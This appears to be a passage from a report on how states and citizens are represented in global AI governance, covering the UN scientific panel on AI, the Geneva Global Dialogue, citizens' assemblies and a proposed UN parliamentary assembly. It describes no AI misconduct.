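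The organisers of the Global Dialogue ran no more than two thematic discussions at a time, partly to help small delegations, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. But there were also 59 side events, of which a delegation of one or two people could attend only a few. Three foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry supported the attendance of selected participants from developing countries. At least 30 UN members sent no delegation.

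Small states can pool their staff. In the climate talks, small island states relied for years on lawyers from a London research organisation, who knew the texts as well as many large delegations did. An AI body could similarly pay for a shared team of technical advisers. Population weighting would not help these governments and might discourage them from coming, since a small state has little reason to send its only AI specialist abroad for a negligible share of the votes.

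### Forty experts

The UN's scientific panel on AI was meant to give every government the same evidence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, sets out how its members are chosen. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for three-year terms, and the Assembly appoints them. The list must balance regions and genders, include candidates from developing countries and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

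More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General chose 19 women and 21 men. Based on the countries listed for them by IISD, a Canadian research institute, they are divided among the UN's regional groups as follows.

| Regional group | Share of UN members | Share of world population | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
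| Western Europe and others | 15% | about 11% | 15 (38%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 28% | about 58% | 10 (25%) |
| Africa | 28% | about 18% | 8 (20%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 17% | about 8% | 4 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 12% | about 4% | 3 (8%) |

The Western group, which includes the United States and Canada, has a share of seats more than three times its share of the world's population. Africa's share of seats is slightly larger than its share of population but smaller than its share of states. If seats were allocated by population, India and China would have about seven each and the United States one or two. China and the United States actually have two each, and India has one.

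The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so an Indian computer scientist on it doesn't speak for India or for Indians. Expertise in AI is also unevenly spread. Regional balance can still affect which problems the panel studies and whose data it trusts. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

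Article 19 (2025), a freedom-of-expression organisation, published a joint letter from civil society groups that criticised an early draft of the resolution as "government-centric" and asked for safeguards against domination by states or companies. Governments still made the final decision. The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The other 72 members didn't take part. Some may have stayed away deliberately, but their absence suggests that participation can be low even when every state has a vote.

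The United States, which had asked for the vote, called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine couldn't reject the Russian member without opposing the other 39.

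### Who could speak in Geneva

Companies, universities and civil society groups needed accreditation for the Global Dialogue. Nobody could attend purely as an individual, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Individuals could send written comments beforehand, and the organisers received 1,532 submissions in all.

Speaking rights varied by session. Under the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, only governments would speak in the high-level governmental segments, while everyone else could listen. These segments were scheduled for two and a half hours, less than a minute for each of the 163 delegations that eventually came. Other plenary sessions mixed governments with companies, academics and civil society. One governmental and one non-governmental representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions, and participants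 had to sign up in advance to speak from the floor.

In Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter from April, 32 civil society organisations had asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to non-governmental participants, for formats in which they and governments could answer each other directly, and for help with visas and travel. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions called the Dialogue an important start, but found few opportunities for direct exchange with governments and too little representation of women and Indigenous peoples. They repeated the request for visa help, especially for people from developing countries, and asked the organisers to confirm speakers and settle panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

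Groups from developing countries also had a more basic complaint. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) argued that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" because companies profit from labour, minerals, energy and water in countries that have no say over the technology. It called for publicly owned global compute and heavier obligations for rich countries. The two networks behind it say they have 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

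Their governments shared some of these concerns. South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, rejected decisions by "a handful of large economies alone" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But according to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77's statement didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while the civil society networks wanted AI development to rest on human rights. Giving the Group of 77's members a vote therefore doesn't necessarily represent what campaigners in those countries want. The campaigners weren't elected either, and 71 organisations can't claim to represent several billion people.

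The first Dialogue produced only a co-chairs' summary, but the next one, in May 2027, could have more effect. The resolution requires its co-chairs to hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance, taking contributions from others into account. Non-governmental participants will therefore have less control over the part of the process most likely to influence later rules.

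### Drawing citizens by lot

At a UN consultation in March, Davies (2026) represented a network of researchers who want to bring "diverse publics" into AI governance (*Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*). One way to do this is a *citizens' assembly*, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations.

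The best-known global attempt, the Global Assembly, concerned climate change. In 2021 its organisers used a map of population density to draw 100 places at random, giving crowded areas a greater chance. Organisations near each place recruited a few candidates, and a second lottery picked 100 people who together resembled the world's population in sex, age, education, region and attitudes to climate change. About 18 came from India and 18 from China. The members met online, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

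A lottery like this largely avoids the problem in the three-country example, because people from one country can disagree. If 34 per cent of the world supported a cap, a fair random sample of 100 would show a majority in favour less than once in a thousand draws. But such a sample has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can't settle a close question. It would also include someone from Tuvalu only about once in 8,000 draws. People who can spare weeks for discussion may differ from those who refuse, and whoever writes the briefing material can influence the result. Meta, for instance, had an interest in the answers when it paid for a 2023 exercise on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in four countries.

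There is little sign that the 2021 declaration changed what governments agreed in Glasgow. National assemblies have had more effect when someone with power promised to act on the result. In Ireland, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but the resulting law weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly on AI would need governments to commit at least to answering each recommendation publicly, and they might still break that commitment if they disliked a recommendation.

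### A parliament at the UN

Since 2007 a campaign has called for a UN parliamentary assembly. National parliaments would send members at first, and voters could elect them directly later. Supporters argue that the General Assembly could create it as an advisory body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, without amending the Charter and so without a Security Council veto.

Most proposals give large countries more seats in total but fewer per person, as the European Parliament already does. Germany has 96 members there, one for about every 870,000 people, while Malta has six, one for about every 95,000. A world assembly of 800 could do the same by giving each of the 193 UN members two seats and allocating the remaining 414 by population.

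| Country | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| India | 76 | 19 million |
| China | 72 | 20 million |
| United States | 19 | 18 million |
| Tuvalu | 2 | 5,000 |

The large countries would have similar numbers of people per seat, and very small ones would gain most. More importantly, each member would vote separately, unlike in a weighted vote of governments. India's 76 members could include opposition politicians, and some might vote with American or Nigerian colleagues against their own government.

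China's 72 members would probably all vote the same way, because its ruling party would control their selection. If India's members divided 40 to 36, India would move the result by four votes and China by 72. Supporters could admit only members from freely elected parliaments, but this would exclude much of the world's population and almost certainly keep China out. They could also accept the imbalance while the assembly was only advisory, because a bloc of 72 could then win a debate without being able to impose a rule.

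The obvious objection to both kinds of assembly is that they have no power over states. Neither could make the United States limit a training run or make China open a data centre to inspectors. They might even do harm if governments cited them as proof of public consent but ignored their recommendations.

Supporters reply that an advisory assembly can acquire power. The European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with few powers. Voters first elected it in 1979. It began to share lawmaking with governments on equal terms in 1993 and later helped write the EU's AI Act. But this took decades, and governments had to agree by treaty to each extension of its powers. The Pan-African Parliament, which first met in 2004, is still advisory.

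An assembly could be useful sooner if it questioned delegations in public. If India's government voted against a cap that most Indian members of the assembly supported, its ministers would have to explain the vote to people who could campaign against them at the next election. An unelected government wouldn't face that pressure.
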